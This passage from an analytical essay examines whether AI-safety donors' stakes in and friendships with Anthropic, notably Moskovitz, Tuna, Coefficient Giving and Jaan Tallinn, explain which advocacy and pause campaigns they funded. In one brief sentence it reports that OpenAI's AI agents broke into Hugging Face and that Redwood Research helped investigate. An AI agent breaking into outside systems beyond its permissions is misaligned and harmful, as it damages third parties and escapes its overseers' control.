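The couple also seem to give through other channels. By Coacci's count, they had donated more than $4 billion by November 2025, including more than $600 million that year, which leaves roughly $3.4 billion from before 2025. The foundation's tax returns show only about $1.6 billion in charitable spending from its first filing to June 2024. It was then spending less than $400 million a year, so the last six months of 2024 can't explain much of the gap. Well over $1 billion probably went through other accounts or organisations,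 and one of those could hold the Anthropic shares.

Levine's refusal to name the nonprofit is also weak evidence that the shares are somewhere other than Good Ventures. Even with the usual extension, Good Ventures had to file its return for the year to June 2025 by May 2026. If that return listed the shares, anyone could have looked up the name Levine withheld in November. The evidence is weak because spokespeople sometimes refuse to confirm public facts.

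### What the transfer changed

Moskovitz and Tuna can no longer take back the shares or keep the money from selling them. By the close of the first day of trading, the shares had gained nearly $8 billion in value since the couple gave them away. Coacci put Moskovitz's remaining personal fortune at $10 billion, so keeping the stake could have nearly doubled it. The couple may not have expected so large a rise, but people who wanted to get richer from Anthropic would hardly have given the shares away in early 2025.

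The transfer probably changed the couple's motives less than these sums suggest. In 2010 they signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away at least half of one's wealth, and Coacci described their goal as donating as much as they could as quickly as possible. Much of the money would probably have gone to charity even if they had kept the shares, so their main financial reason to want a high share price was already that it would fund more grants.

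How much say Moskovitz and Tuna now have over those grants depends on which nonprofit holds the shares. They would have a great deal at Good Ventures, where, according to its June 2024 return, Tuna was president, Moskovitz was secretary and treasurer, and they held two of the three board seats. If the shares went into a donor-advised fund, the couple can only recommend grants, but sponsors usually follow the donor's advice. The conflict of interest would be much weaker if they had given the shares to a charity whose spending they do not influence. Levine could have settled the question by naming the nonprofit, which would have helped the couple most if the charity was independent.

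### How far the grants depend on Anthropic

If Good Ventures does hold the shares, the fall in Anthropic's price in the nine days after the listing would have cost it about $1.8 billion, nearly five times what it spent on charity in the year to June 2024. The foundation would still have been billions of dollars richer than if the couple had never invested, but it could hardly plan its giving without thinking about Anthropic's share price.

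TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for this kind of scrutiny just as the need for it grew. The nonprofit is Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds. In July 2026 OpenAI brought it in to help investigate how the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The warning mainly concerns future gifts from people who own shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, and the article traces Coefficient's money so far to the couple's Facebook wealth. If Good Ventures holds the Anthropic stake, however, Coefficient's budget is already exposed to a fall in AI shares.

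Coefficient funds many causes besides AI safety, so if its main donor lost money on Anthropic, it could protect its AI safety grants by giving less to global health. It expected to give away about $2 billion in 2026, and TNW reports that roughly half of this was a one-off increase for global health charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. But Coefficient might not do so, because people who care about malaria would have a strong case for sharing the cuts more evenly.

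Bass goes much further than TNW and argues that if Anthropic failed, many of the organisations that fund AI safety would fail with it. Good Ventures' tax returns suggest that it would survive. It had $7.94 billion in June 2024, before the couple gave away the Anthropic shares. That was enough for 21 years of giving at that year's rate, or about 13 years at $600 million a year, roughly what the couple gave in 2025. A crash that ruined Anthropic would probably also lower the value of other technology shares, and Good Ventures may own a lot of those. But even if it lost its entire Anthropic stake and half of everything else, it would still have about $4 billion.

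The couple's foundation could therefore survive without Anthropic, but it would have much more to give if Anthropic did well. That pressure is weaker than the one Bass describes, but it could still affect a decision about a campaign against the company.

When Semafor asked Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, in September 2026 about the impression that Coefficient was the "Anthropic Foundation", he said it definitely was not. He added that he didn't think Coefficient had the same personal stakes as others in the hostility between the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of the $7 billion it had given away by then came from Facebook wealth, which supports him. But its next grants could be funded by a foundation with nearly half its assets in Anthropic. Coefficient's budget would then depend partly on how Anthropic fared against OpenAI, whatever Berger and his colleagues felt about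 the two companies.

### What Moskovitz has said about Anthropic

On the day of the listing, Moskovitz told the Times in a statement that he and Tuna had invested to promote safety, not racing. He said AI was moving too fast and that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." The Times reported that he had already worried in several social media posts that Anthropic, and AI in general, was advancing too quickly for society to control.

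This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the stake silences Moskovitz. He criticised Anthropic by name on the day when more investors were watching it than ever before, and he asked every leading lab to slow down, not just Anthropic's rivals. A donor who only wanted to protect the shares could have attacked OpenAI or said nothing. An industry-wide slowdown would probably lower the shares' value, so he was arguing against the financial interest of the nonprofit that holds them.

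But he gave up little by making the statement. Anthropic had already sold its new shares to investors, so he could not reduce the $80 billion it raised. Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus had warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so he told those investors little that was new. The shares involved were less than 1% of the company, so he could not force it to slow down. His request concerned the pace of AI development, so it does not confirm a report that he had sought to delay the listing.

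Other critics were much harsher. On the same day, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI on their own. The speakers included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic in September over safety. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to "get everyone killed". In his published statement, Moskovitz made a request to the labs but did not propose a ban, a law or a penalty.

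His milder tone could come from the stake, from friendship with Anthropic's leaders, or from a sincere belief that they are more careful than their competitors. His history with OpenAI doesn't show which. The Times reported that he donated to OpenAI early on and fell out with its leaders as it became more commercial. This suggests that he turns against labs when they put commercial success first, and his criticism of Anthropic fits that pattern. But he seems to have broken more sharply with OpenAI than with Anthropic, as one would expect if his Anthropic shares influenced him.

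Moskovitz's posts from before the transfer would be a better test, because he then stood to gain personally from a high share price. If he was just as critical in 2023 and 2024, personal profit was probably not holding him back. If he began to speak out only after giving the shares away, the prospect of profit might have held him back earlier, although AI's rapid progress since then could also explain the change.

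Even a very outspoken donor might not fund a campaign. Moskovitz can make a statement in a few minutes, but a protest group needs salaries for years and may embarrass its funders. Coefficient's staff investigate and recommend most of the grants, and they have their own views about protest and their own ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz may sincerely want the labs to slow down and still not fund pickets outside their offices, because he expects pickets to fail or because nobody at Coefficient has recommended them.

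## Whether Anthropic ties explain the campaign grants Coefficient Giving did not make

In a late 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, wrote that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had given her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause in AI development as a policy or a campaign goal. She said she now knew the real reason was that "they serve Anthropic's interests". She believed the staff had lied to her and tried to make her feel stupid so that she would drop the idea.

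### What Elmore heard and what she inferred

Elmore dealt with Open Philanthropy directly, so her account that it turned the idea down and gave reasons is firsthand. Her post does not include those reasons or name the people who gave them. The motive she attributes to Open Philanthropy is her inference, and she did not explain how she reached it.

Her account from 2023 suggests a somewhat different motive. That July, Elmore (2023) asked for donations on Manifund, a website where small projects raise money, to campaign for a moratorium on AI development. She had left her job at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, to do this. She was appalled by some of what people in AI safety had told her. Several were afraid to do things the AI companies disliked, because the companies might stop cooperating with their organisation or with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that was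 then testing the labs' models.

This is fairly good evidence that fear of losing access discouraged campaigning in mid-2023. It is much weaker evidence about Open Philanthropy, because Elmore did not say any of these people worked there. They also feared losing access to AI companies in general, not Anthropic in particular, and she did not report that anyone mentioned shares. At the time, even Elmore thought strategies that relied on the labs' cooperation were worth keeping, as long as others applied outside pressure.

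She may have learned more in the next two years. Her explanation could also have hardened because she fell out with the effective altruism movement, a break she compared to losing an extended family. But even in 2025, when she described why people in the movement dismiss a pause, she mostly pointed to their reputation with the industry and their access to it. Her accusation is therefore compatible with a grantmaker serving Anthropic's interests because of shares or friendships, or because it thinks the world is safer if Anthropic stays ahead.

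Cost was probably not the obstacle. Elmore put PauseAI US's annual budget at $440,000, about 0.02% of the $2 billion that Coefficient expected to give away in 2026. If Coefficient stayed away, it was because of its opinion of the work, or because the grant would take up staff time or harm its reputation or relationships. As another forum user told Elmore, a decision not to fund a group can mean anything from strong opposition to a judgement that it fell just short of the bar.

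### The case against the funder on LessWrong

Michael Dickens, who writes about charitable giving, made a broader accusation on the forum LessWrong in 2024: he thought Open Philanthropy was reluctant to do anything to stop the AI companies, or to fund anyone who was trying. Until about a year earlier, he had considered it the gold standard of careful analysis. He now considered it untrustworthy on AI safety, though probably still good on other causes. He also listed its ties to Anthropic, including Moskovitz's investment. The friendships between senior people at the two organisations especially troubled him, because he believed that friends often bias a person more than money does.

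Dickens inferred from the public record of grants and Anthropic ties that the ties helped to explain the grants. He claimed no inside knowledge, called his view a "sense", and expected that many others would have more useful things to say. He may well be right, but a funder with no ties could show the same pattern of grants if it thought that hostile campaigns backfire.

One commenter who replied to Dickens reported seeing Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain several efforts to explain AI's risks plainly to policymakers. Its usual objection, as the commenter understood it, was that the messengers were too inexperienced and might do damage. The commenter thought this trade-off was real but that Open Philanthropy had repeatedly judged it badly, partly because it was biased toward trusting the labs. The commenter also thought it had steered many talented people into work on model testing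 and responsible scaling policies, the voluntary commitments that Karnofsky promoted.

Blocking a project is more worrying than refusing it a grant, since a funder that merely dislikes a project can leave it alone. The commenter did not name any of the efforts, so nobody can check whether the messengers were inexperienced. The commenter also said the blocking had become less severe over time and that some of it might have prevented harm. On another thread, a participant reported hearing a few people complain that Open Philanthropy made it harder to advocate publicly for AI safety because it feared the effect on Anthropic. This is the most direct version of the accusation, but it is second-hand and anonymous.

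### What the funder's staff said

Muehlhauser led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI policy and had left Anthropic's board in May 2024. By 21 November 2024 he had answered the critics in *lukeprog's Quick takes*. He wrote that his team turned down most of what it saw for many different reasons, that people could not tell from a refusal which reason applied, and that most of the guesses he had heard were wrong. Often the team thought a project was good but better suited to another donor.

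He also said that frontier AI companies were creating enormous risks and taking inadequate precautions, and that people should criticise specific reckless behaviour. Several grantees regularly did so in their official communications, but he thought such criticism was too rare. Groups funded on his team's advice also regularly proposed policies that nearly all frontier labs seemed to oppose.

When some readers doubted this, Muehlhauser posted a list of examples that a colleague had compiled carelessly. Two of the critics on it were journalists at Future Perfect, a section of Vox that Open Philanthropy had never funded, and he withdrew them after a reader asked. A third worked at ARC, which had at least received money in 2022. The remaining examples still count against the idea that grantees had to keep quiet about the labs. But he was defending criticism and policy proposals, and he did not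 say that his team had funded a protest group or a lawsuit. A researcher who criticises a company's safety plan threatens the company much less than an organisation that exists to stop it.

Muehlhauser conceded that some organisations may prefer donors who lack Open Philanthropy's past or present connections to AI companies. His team could help such groups because it also advised more than 20 other philanthropists, and had moved tens of millions of dollars of their money within a year to organisations working on catastrophic risks. So if Moskovitz's Anthropic stake were the only obstacle to funding a campaign, staff could recommend the campaign to a donor with no stake in the company. If they never do so, the obstacle is more likely to be their own judgement or ties.

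Other donors may be only a limited alternative to Good Ventures, though. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser disputed the figure, particularly for AI policy, and Habryka offered to bet on it. Both agreed that the other donors turned down most of the recommendations they received.

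Another Open Philanthropy staff member, writing in a personal capacity, was unsure what to make of Elmore and PauseAI. To this person, raising public awareness of the danger seemed very good, but a call for a pause might put off the experts policymakers defer to, and activists of this kind sometimes overstated their claims. The staff member also objected to ControlAI, a campaign group, calling responsible scaling policies harmful safety-washing, because this risked discouraging companies from adopting any. The staff member agreed that the policies were insufficient and thought ControlAI should have said that instead.

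These are ordinary strategic reasons, and a person with no connection to Anthropic could hold all of them. The reason concerning responsible scaling policies is the most awkward for the funder. Anthropic had adopted such a policy, and Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready*, in October 2023, that he had spent much of the previous few months helping to get others adopted. A campaign against the policies therefore opposed a project of the funder's co-founder, and staff would have had reason to dislike it even if Anthropic had been worth nothing.

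Muehlhauser has described a similar outlook. In another post he wrote that people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone should argue for that view loudly and repeatedly, because lack of political will was the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. But he credited most of the concrete progress so far, such as government AI safety institutes and chip export controls, to dozens of people who had worked for years mostly behind the scenes. A grantmaker who believes this will tend to fund people who work that way.

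### Habryka's explanation: reputation and party politics

Habryka also replied to Dickens. Although he is one of Open Philanthropy's harshest critics, he thought Dickens had blamed the wrong thing. In his view, the funder avoided anyone who might embarrass it, say something strange in public, annoy its allies or strain Moskovitz's relationships. It also refused to fund policy work that was even slightly right of centre. He attributed this to Moskovitz's activity in the Democratic Party rather than to conflicts of interest.

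Anthropic was only a minor part of this account. Habryka thought criticising the company was "slightly risky" for a grantee, and that Open Philanthropy had once been much worse about it. He named many organisations that he believed could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Muehlhauser once ran, and several training programmes for young people. Most of the organisations he named had no obvious quarrel with Anthropic.

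Habryka had a grievance against Open Philanthropy, which had stopped funding most of Lightcone's projects, so he would be expected to give the most damaging explanation available. Yet he accused it of timidity, which is less damaging than accusing it of being corrupted by Anthropic shares. This makes his account more credible than a similar statement from the funder would be.

Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, although he said Habryka had greatly exaggerated the limits. When Good Ventures withdrew from a handful of smaller causes in 2024, Moskovitz wrote about the burdens of grantmaking other than the money, including his anxiety about retribution for the couple's political work. Those causes included insect welfare and the possible moral status of AI systems, and protecting Anthropic's share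 price is not a plausible reason for dropping either.

Habryka also guessed, with much uncertainty, that Redwood Research could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy, but Coefficient has since become Redwood's funder.

Fear of embarrassment is a much better explanation than party politics for why a funder would avoid PauseAI US. The group is not conservative and describes itself as a coalition of all kinds of people, but protests are public and their organisers can't control what everyone at them says. A specialist in government relations said that opponents had tied AI safety groups to their funders in the press, for example in Politico, and that this had raised the risk for any prominent donor who supported policy work in Washington.

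Habryka's account also allows the Anthropic ties a larger role than the words "slightly risky" suggest. He thought a grantee could safely mix praise with criticism of Anthropic, but that telling the company it was harmful or should stop would count as poor judgement. Adversarial campaigns make those claims and demands. If grantees had to avoid straining Moskovitz's relationships, those presumably included his relationship with Anthropic, whose board meetings he attended. The explanation based on reputation therefore partly overlaps with the one based on Anthropic ties.

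### Whether the dates fit

If the Anthropic shares caused the caution, it should have begun or grown after Moskovitz bought them in May 2021. If Karnofsky's marriage was the main cause, the caution should have eased after July 2023, the last month he helped run the organisation (Berger 2024, *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*).

| Date | Ties and events at the labs | What the funder did |
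|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Moskovitz has not yet invested in Anthropic | Describes its AI policy grants, citing expert research that reached lawmakers |
| 2022 | Moskovitz owns Anthropic shares and Karnofsky helps run Open Philanthropy | Funds nearly everyone on Habryka's later list, directly or indirectly, by his account |
| 2023 | Karnofsky stops helping to run it after July | Declines to explore a pause, by Elmore's account |
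| November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returns | Grows more relaxed about criticism of OpenAI, by Habryka's account |
| 2024 | Muehlhauser leaves Anthropic's board in May | Good Ventures withdraws from several smaller causes |
| October 2025 | The couple's former stake is worth perhaps $1.4 billion | Good Ventures reopens to some of those causes and to more right-of-centre AI policy |

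The preference for quiet influence predates the Anthropic shares. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* gives an example of success in which experts briefed powerful people and the public played no part. Ash Carter and other scholars presented a report on the Soviet nuclear arsenal to US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who later that year introduced a law that paid for former Soviet states to decommission their weapons. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* similarly says that the field was at first so small that the money went mainly to research centres and to programmes that trained new researchers. One of these was a student side project that received $250,000 in 2019 and grew into MATS, now a large training programme.

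However, even if the strategy made sense in 2020, Open Philanthropy could have changed it in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Well-known people signed it, and Elmore argued that the letter had shown the public was ready to listen and that AI safety groups were slow to notice. If she was right, Open Philanthropy's original reasons for the strategy don't explain why it kept the strategy after the letter. The ties could have made its staff slower to change their minds, and the dates can't rule this out.

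The grants of 2022 are harder to reconcile with the accusation about shares. Moskovitz had owned the stake for at least seven months by the start of that year, and Karnofsky, who had the closest tie to Anthropic, was helping to run the organisation. Yet it still funded nearly everyone whom Habryka later described as shut out. One commenter suggested that the exclusions came afterwards because Karnofsky had stepped back, leaving an organisation that behaved more like a conventional, risk-averse foundation. If his marriage had been the main cause of the caution, one would expect his stepping back to reduce it.

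But most of the people on Habryka's list were researchers and writers, so the 2022 grants are weak evidence of how Open Philanthropy would have treated people picketing a lab. The stake was also worth far less in 2022. A donor who didn't think about it then might have thought about it a great deal in 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at more than $180 billion.

Good Ventures became more flexible about what it would fund in October 2025, while the value of the Anthropic stake was growing quickly. This suggests that its limits depended on something other than the stake's value, but the evidence is weak because the causes it reopened would have done Anthropic little harm. A better test would be whether the new flexibility ever extends to campaigns against the labs. If Coefficient comes to fund conservative groups and other controversial work but still no protests, Moskovitz's party politics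 will no longer explain why it leaves them out.

### Whether the targets fit

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, he returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Habryka thought this destroyed what remained of Open Philanthropy's relationship with OpenAI, so the funder had no goodwill left to protect and no longer minded if people criticised the company. He thought criticising Anthropic was still slightly risky.

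This pattern is more consistent with a wish to keep access to the labs than with a wish to protect shares. Open Philanthropy had been sensitive about OpenAI without owning any of it, and became less so when the relationship broke down. Elmore's contacts also described a concern about access in mid-2023, when they feared losing the cooperation of the companies in general. But an investor in Anthropic would have a financial reason to welcome criticism of Anthropic's largest rival, so the change is also compatible with the shares having mattered. OpenAI's conduct in the crisis also gave people with no stake in either company a reason to think worse of it.

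All this is based on one observer's impression. The observer did not describe any particular grantee that suffered for criticising OpenAI before the crisis or escaped trouble afterwards. The account also does not cover Karnofsky's years on OpenAI's board, when there was hardly any protest to fund.

Meta is a useful comparison because Moskovitz made his fortune there, when it was called Facebook. The staff member who was unsure about PauseAI approved of one of its protests, at which activists gave Meta's employees a paper about the risks of releasing AI models openly. If the main concern had been the value of the donor's holdings, this protest should have been unwelcome too. But it was very polite, and the paper came from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that Open Philanthropy funds. The staff member liked the protest because it might start a productive discussion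 inside Meta. By that reasoning, a similar protest at Anthropic should have been just as welcome, and a loud protest at either company would have been unwelcome.

Coefficient Giving's caution seems to have come mainly from a long-standing belief in working with insiders and a fear of embarrassment, though access to the labs probably added to it. The evidence that Moskovitz's shares changed a decision is weak. The evidence that friendships did is only a little better, mostly because their influence is hard to separate from that of shared beliefs.

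### What the grant lists contain

Open Philanthropy's published grants show that it was willing to pay for advocacy. According to its *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, its grants in early 2025 included $2,320,000 to Global Shield for advocacy on global catastrophic risks. GovAI received $2,995,207 in general support that February, and an AI governance programme at the University of Oxford received $5,423,018. Open Philanthropy's *San José State University AI Research* also lists $582,000 over two years for Good Ancestors, an Australian group that argues for policies to prevent catastrophes. The staff member who commented on PauseAI also named the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and the policy analyst Sam Hammond as recipients of advocacy money.

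None of these grants went to a group that pickets AI labs, sues them or exists to campaign against them. They are too few, and end too early, to rule out such a grant by Coefficient later in 2025 or in 2026. PauseAI US seems to have received nothing from Coefficient by the end of 2025. When Elmore named some of the group's funders then, she listed the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn's grant programme. She mentioned Open Philanthropy only to say it had given her "the runaround".

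These grants also weaken one innocent explanation for the missing campaign grants. Muehlhauser wrote that most of his team's AI money went to training people and producing basic knowledge, not to advocating specific measures, because so much about the risks was uncertain. That describes most of the budget, but the funder plainly makes exceptions for advocates who talk to officials. Protest groups, by contrast, put pressure on companies instead of persuading people in power. Coefficient Giving may also be taking more interest in persuading the public, since around December 2025 it was hiring a grantmaker to help build up strategic communications among organisations working on AI governance.

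Even a complete search of the database could miss the grants that matter most. Coefficient Giving promises in *Our Process for Publishing Grants* to list the vast majority of its grants, usually within a few months, so a grant made in the autumn of 2026 might not be public by December. It occasionally withholds a grant if publication could endanger the recipient or make the work much less effective, especially in sensitive political or legal settings. A lawsuit or hostile campaign against a lab could easily meet that description. In mid-2025 Coefficient also stopped writing a short summary for most new grants, which makes it harder to tell what the money was for.

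Coefficient Giving usually recommends grants rather than paying them itself. The payment can come from Good Ventures, another arm of Coefficient, or charities that run donor-advised funds, such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, so some grants would not appear in Good Ventures' tax returns. Secret support for campaigners is possible but not very likely, since a funder afraid of embarrassment would risk more by giving secretly and being found out than by giving openly.

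### Refusals without reasons

Coefficient's grant lists leave out the proposals it turned down, and even the applicants may not learn why they were rejected. The Center for AI Policy, a small group that lobbied the US Congress for rules on advanced AI, ran out of money and shut down in 2025. Its director had emailed and spoken with several AI safety donors, but knew only that they considered the group less valuable than their other options. The Open Philanthropy staff member quoted earlier had thought the group was doing good work, but had warned that a grant had to meet a higher standard than personal enthusiasm, and that standard may be the full explanation.

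There are decent reasons for this silence. A detailed rejection takes time, can start an argument and may hurt a group's chances with other donors. The staff member added that growing hostility toward the funder limited how open it could be without harming its partners. But the silence also leaves other people to guess, and those who know about the marriage and the shares will probably guess that Anthropic was the reason. According to Habryka, grantees also had to guess what the funder wanted, because Open Philanthropy never told anyone to avoid controversy but gave less money to those who didn't infer that they should. If so, some groups may have dropped plans for campaigns against Anthropic before writing a proposal.

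The reasons Open Philanthropy gave Elmore in 2023 would be better evidence than any of these guesses. If they matched the reasons its staff member gave publicly, about expert opinion and exaggerated claims, they would apply equally to a campaign against a lab where the funder had no friends or money. If they specifically concerned Anthropic's position, her accusation would be much stronger.

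## Jaan Tallinn: investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, funder of pause campaigns

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million Series A in May 2021. He gives much of his AI safety money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant programme that Elmore named as a funder of PauseAI US. Much of SFF's money comes from Tallinn, who has also said publicly that governments should limit AI development, including Anthropic's. He is the clearest counterexample to the idea that shares in a lab keep donors from funding its opponents, although the grants to pause campaigns have been smaller than this suggests.

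### From DeepMind to Anthropic

Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from the sale of Skype in 2009. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, he doubted that AI was dangerous until March 2009, when he spent four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Tallinn invested early in DeepMind, which started in 2010, and joined its board. Google bought the company in 2014, so he has probably had no direct stake in it since.

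Kahn (2020) reports in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* that it was instead investing in DeepMind that first made Tallinn worry. Semafor's version is more convincing because it dates the conversation to the year before DeepMind existed. Tallinn also said in a 2018 interview that Yudkowsky's blog posts had persuaded him. If he was worried before he owned shares in any lab, the worry can't be a rationalisation of his investments, and he invested in DeepMind and Anthropic believing that what they were building could be catastrophic.

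The two articles also differ on Tallinn's ties to OpenAI. Kahn calls him an early backer, while Semafor, which interviewed him, reports that he offered to pay for the lab's safety research and met regularly with Dario Amodei but never put money in. When Tallinn heard that Amodei was leaving to start a company, he got in touch immediately. He was torn about investing because he liked the idea of a lab focused on safety but considered a new lab a form of proliferation that could speed up the race.

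Tallinn invested in Anthropic's Series A and Series B. Neither he nor Anthropic seems to have published how much he invested or how much he now holds. For a rough comparison, Moskovitz also invested in the Series A, and his former stake was worth an estimated $8.4 billion at the end of Anthropic's first day of trading. If Tallinn put in as much and sold nothing, his shares were worth at least that. He led the Series A, and lead investors usually put in more than the others, but he may have sold some shares privately since.

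Even half that amount would be several times his earlier fortune. Kahn cites an estimate of $900 million for 2019, and Tallinn said in 2020 that he kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency. His wealth has probably come to depend much more on Anthropic's share price since then, so his recent grants are a better test of the financial explanation than his older ones.

### Money that cares and a voice inside

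Tallinn told Semafor that he invested in AI companies to "displace money that doesn't care". The argument depends on capable founders raising the money they need with or without him. If an investor who worries about catastrophe supplies some of it, the founders need less from investors who only want a profit. They then face less pressure to release products quickly, and may listen to the worried investor's advice.

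The argument was more plausible in 2021 than later. Tallinn believes that Anthropic's founders wanted to limit the influence of profit-seeking venture capitalists on the company's early strategy, and that taking money from him and Moskovitz helped them do so. But the whole Series A was less than 0.2% of the $65 billion Anthropic raised in its 2026 round. Investors concerned about safety could supply most of the money for a small research company, but not for one of the largest companies in the world.

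Instead of taking a seat on Anthropic's board himself, Tallinn argued for Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI and then worked at Open Philanthropy. Tallinn told Semafor he was looking for someone to represent his concerns well. In 2023, critics in Politico objected to a policy grantmaker sitting on Anthropic's board, but that overlap was partly the result of an investor's attempt to make the company safer.

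It is hard to find a decision that Tallinn changed through his influence as an investor. Anthropic did not sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which was published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit Tallinn co-founded. Anthropic's Jack Clark told Semafor that the company's policy was not to sign petitions. Because that policy applied no matter who was asking, the refusal is only modest evidence that Tallinn lacked influence. Tallinn credited Anthropic with delaying the release of its chatbot, Claude, to address safety concerns, but he did not claim to have caused the delay.

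Tallinn said in the same interview that "Plan A failed". He complained of a dissonance between being privately concerned and publicly avoiding any steps to address the problem. He still thought Anthropic was far more careful than any other lab he had seen, but he wasn't sure that it, or anyone, should be doing such dangerous work. He wanted governments to cap the computing power companies may use to train a new model.

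Tallinn's call for a cap on computing power went further than Moskovitz's request, on the day of the listing, that the labs slow down. A cap would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors, and Tallinn called for one while Anthropic still needed to raise billions of dollars from investors. He was therefore willing to argue against his own financial interest as a shareholder. However, his praise for Anthropic may have reassured some of the people his criticism alarmed.

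### Mission hedging

The third reason for investing is financial and does not depend on influencing the lab. In an exchange on LessWrong before Anthropic's listing, Tallinn described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, because he can give more when his net worth is higher and his giving is needed more in worlds where AI progresses faster. This amounts to mission hedging, which means owning assets that gain value when the problem the donor works on gets worse.

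Suppose a donor with $100 million thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will advance fast and an 80% chance that it will advance slowly. Cash would keep its value in both cases. AI shares would grow to $300 million in the fast case and fall to $50 million in the slow one, so their expected value is also $100 million. Suppose too that each $1 million in safety grants does four units of good in the fast case, where the danger is greater, and one unit in the slow case.

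| What the donor holds | Good done if AI is fast (20%) | Good done if AI is slow (80%) | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 100 × 4 = 400 | 100 × 1 = 100 | 160 |
| AI shares | 300 × 4 = 1,200 | 50 × 1 = 50 | 280 |

The shares do 75% more good than cash, even though they are not expected to earn more. This advantage comes entirely from having the money when it is most useful. The advantage would be smaller if the best grants ran out before the donor had spent $300 million.

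The donor also has to sell the shares in time. If the donor can sell only half of them before the danger arrives in the fast case, the expected good falls to 160 units, the same as for cash, and if the donor can sell less than half, cash is better. Tallinn accepted this objection in the exchange, calling illiquidity a big constraint on his philanthropy and saying that his policy "does not work too well" if powerful AI arrives very soon. In the 2018 interview he had gone further and said there was no point in maximising his wealth for a time when money might be meaningless. Anthropic's listing makes the shares much easier to sell, though early investors often have to wait some months after a listing before selling.

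More seriously, the investment might make the fast case more likely. In the example, the shares do 120 more units of good than cash. If the fast case also causes 10,000 units of harm that no grant can undo, an investment that makes it 1.2 percentage points more likely cancels the whole gain. One investor in a $124 million round probably changed the odds by far less, particularly if others would have taken his place. But if the harm includes human extinction, 10,000 units is far too low, and even a tiny change in the odds could outweigh the benefit.

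Tallinn was confident that Anthropic could have raised the money elsewhere, perhaps even on better terms. If he was right, his investment did little to speed up AI. But a donor who wanted only the hedge could have bought shares in large chip makers. Those shares would also rise if AI advanced quickly, they are easy to sell, and buying them from another investor gives an AI lab no new money. So hedging is a reason to own AI-related shares, but it takes one of his other reasons to explain investing in a new lab's funding round.

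Tallinn can also own Anthropic shares as a mission hedge and fund a campaign for a pause that would include Anthropic without contradicting himself.

### What critics wanted him to change

Tallinn said in the exchange that people often ask him why he invests in AI if he worries about it. He thought the critics were usually wrong to imply that AI would have arrived much more slowly without his money, but he conceded that they had a fair point if one thinks about policies instead of single acts. One investor's refusal may change nothing, because another investor steps in, but it could matter if every investor who worries about AI refused. Tallinn noted that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute had followed policies similar to his own.

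His critic in the exchange argued that Anthropic could have lost much of its early support if the AI safety community had refused to back it in 2021. Tallinn replied that the founders would have started the company and raised the money just as easily. He thought investors known for their concern about safety had plausibly helped with early recruiting, but he wasn't sure. Recruiting could matter more than the cash, because money was available from many sources but experienced AI researchers who cared about safety were scarce.

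The critic also acknowledged that refusing to invest would have alienated Anthropic's founders and lost the community both its influence on the company and the returns from its shares. Those returns have since become enormous, which makes the investment look better in hindsight as a way to raise money for safety work, though they don't show whether Anthropic's existence has made the world safer.

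Wei Dai, a computer scientist, gave different reasons for declining a chance to invest in Anthropic. Dai did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or take part in something that seemed likely to increase the danger. Dai also worried about becoming biased in Anthropic's favour, in both thought and speech. People have the same worry about AI safety donors in general.

Tallinn, too, had hesitated because of the risk of signalling approval. He discussed it at the time with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI. Looking back, he did not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined, though he acknowledged that the difference might still emerge.

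His critic suggested that he publish his concerns about a company before investing, so that engineers could read them before applying for a job there. Tallinn didn't address this proposal directly, but answered that outside AI he could hardly remember worrying that a startup would do more harm than good. That may be true, but the suggestion matters most for AI companies, and he had worried about proliferation before he invested in Anthropic. Publishing that worry in 2021 would have weakened his endorsement, and he could still have invested unless Anthropic had then refused his money.

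At the time of this exchange, about two years after he declared Plan A a failure, Tallinn still described his policy as investing and giving away the proceeds. He seems to have meant that his attempt to steer the labs had failed, and he kept the financial part of the plan.

### How SFF chooses grants

Tallinn does not usually pick the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) grants one by one. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a system in which twelve evaluators, called recommenders, assess the applications. Each recommender estimates how much good the first dollars to a group would do and how quickly the benefit of further dollars declines. Tallinn makes a similar estimate of the value of letting each recommender direct more of the money. Software then simulates many ways of dividing the budget among the recommenders, who adjust their estimates as they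 discuss the applications.

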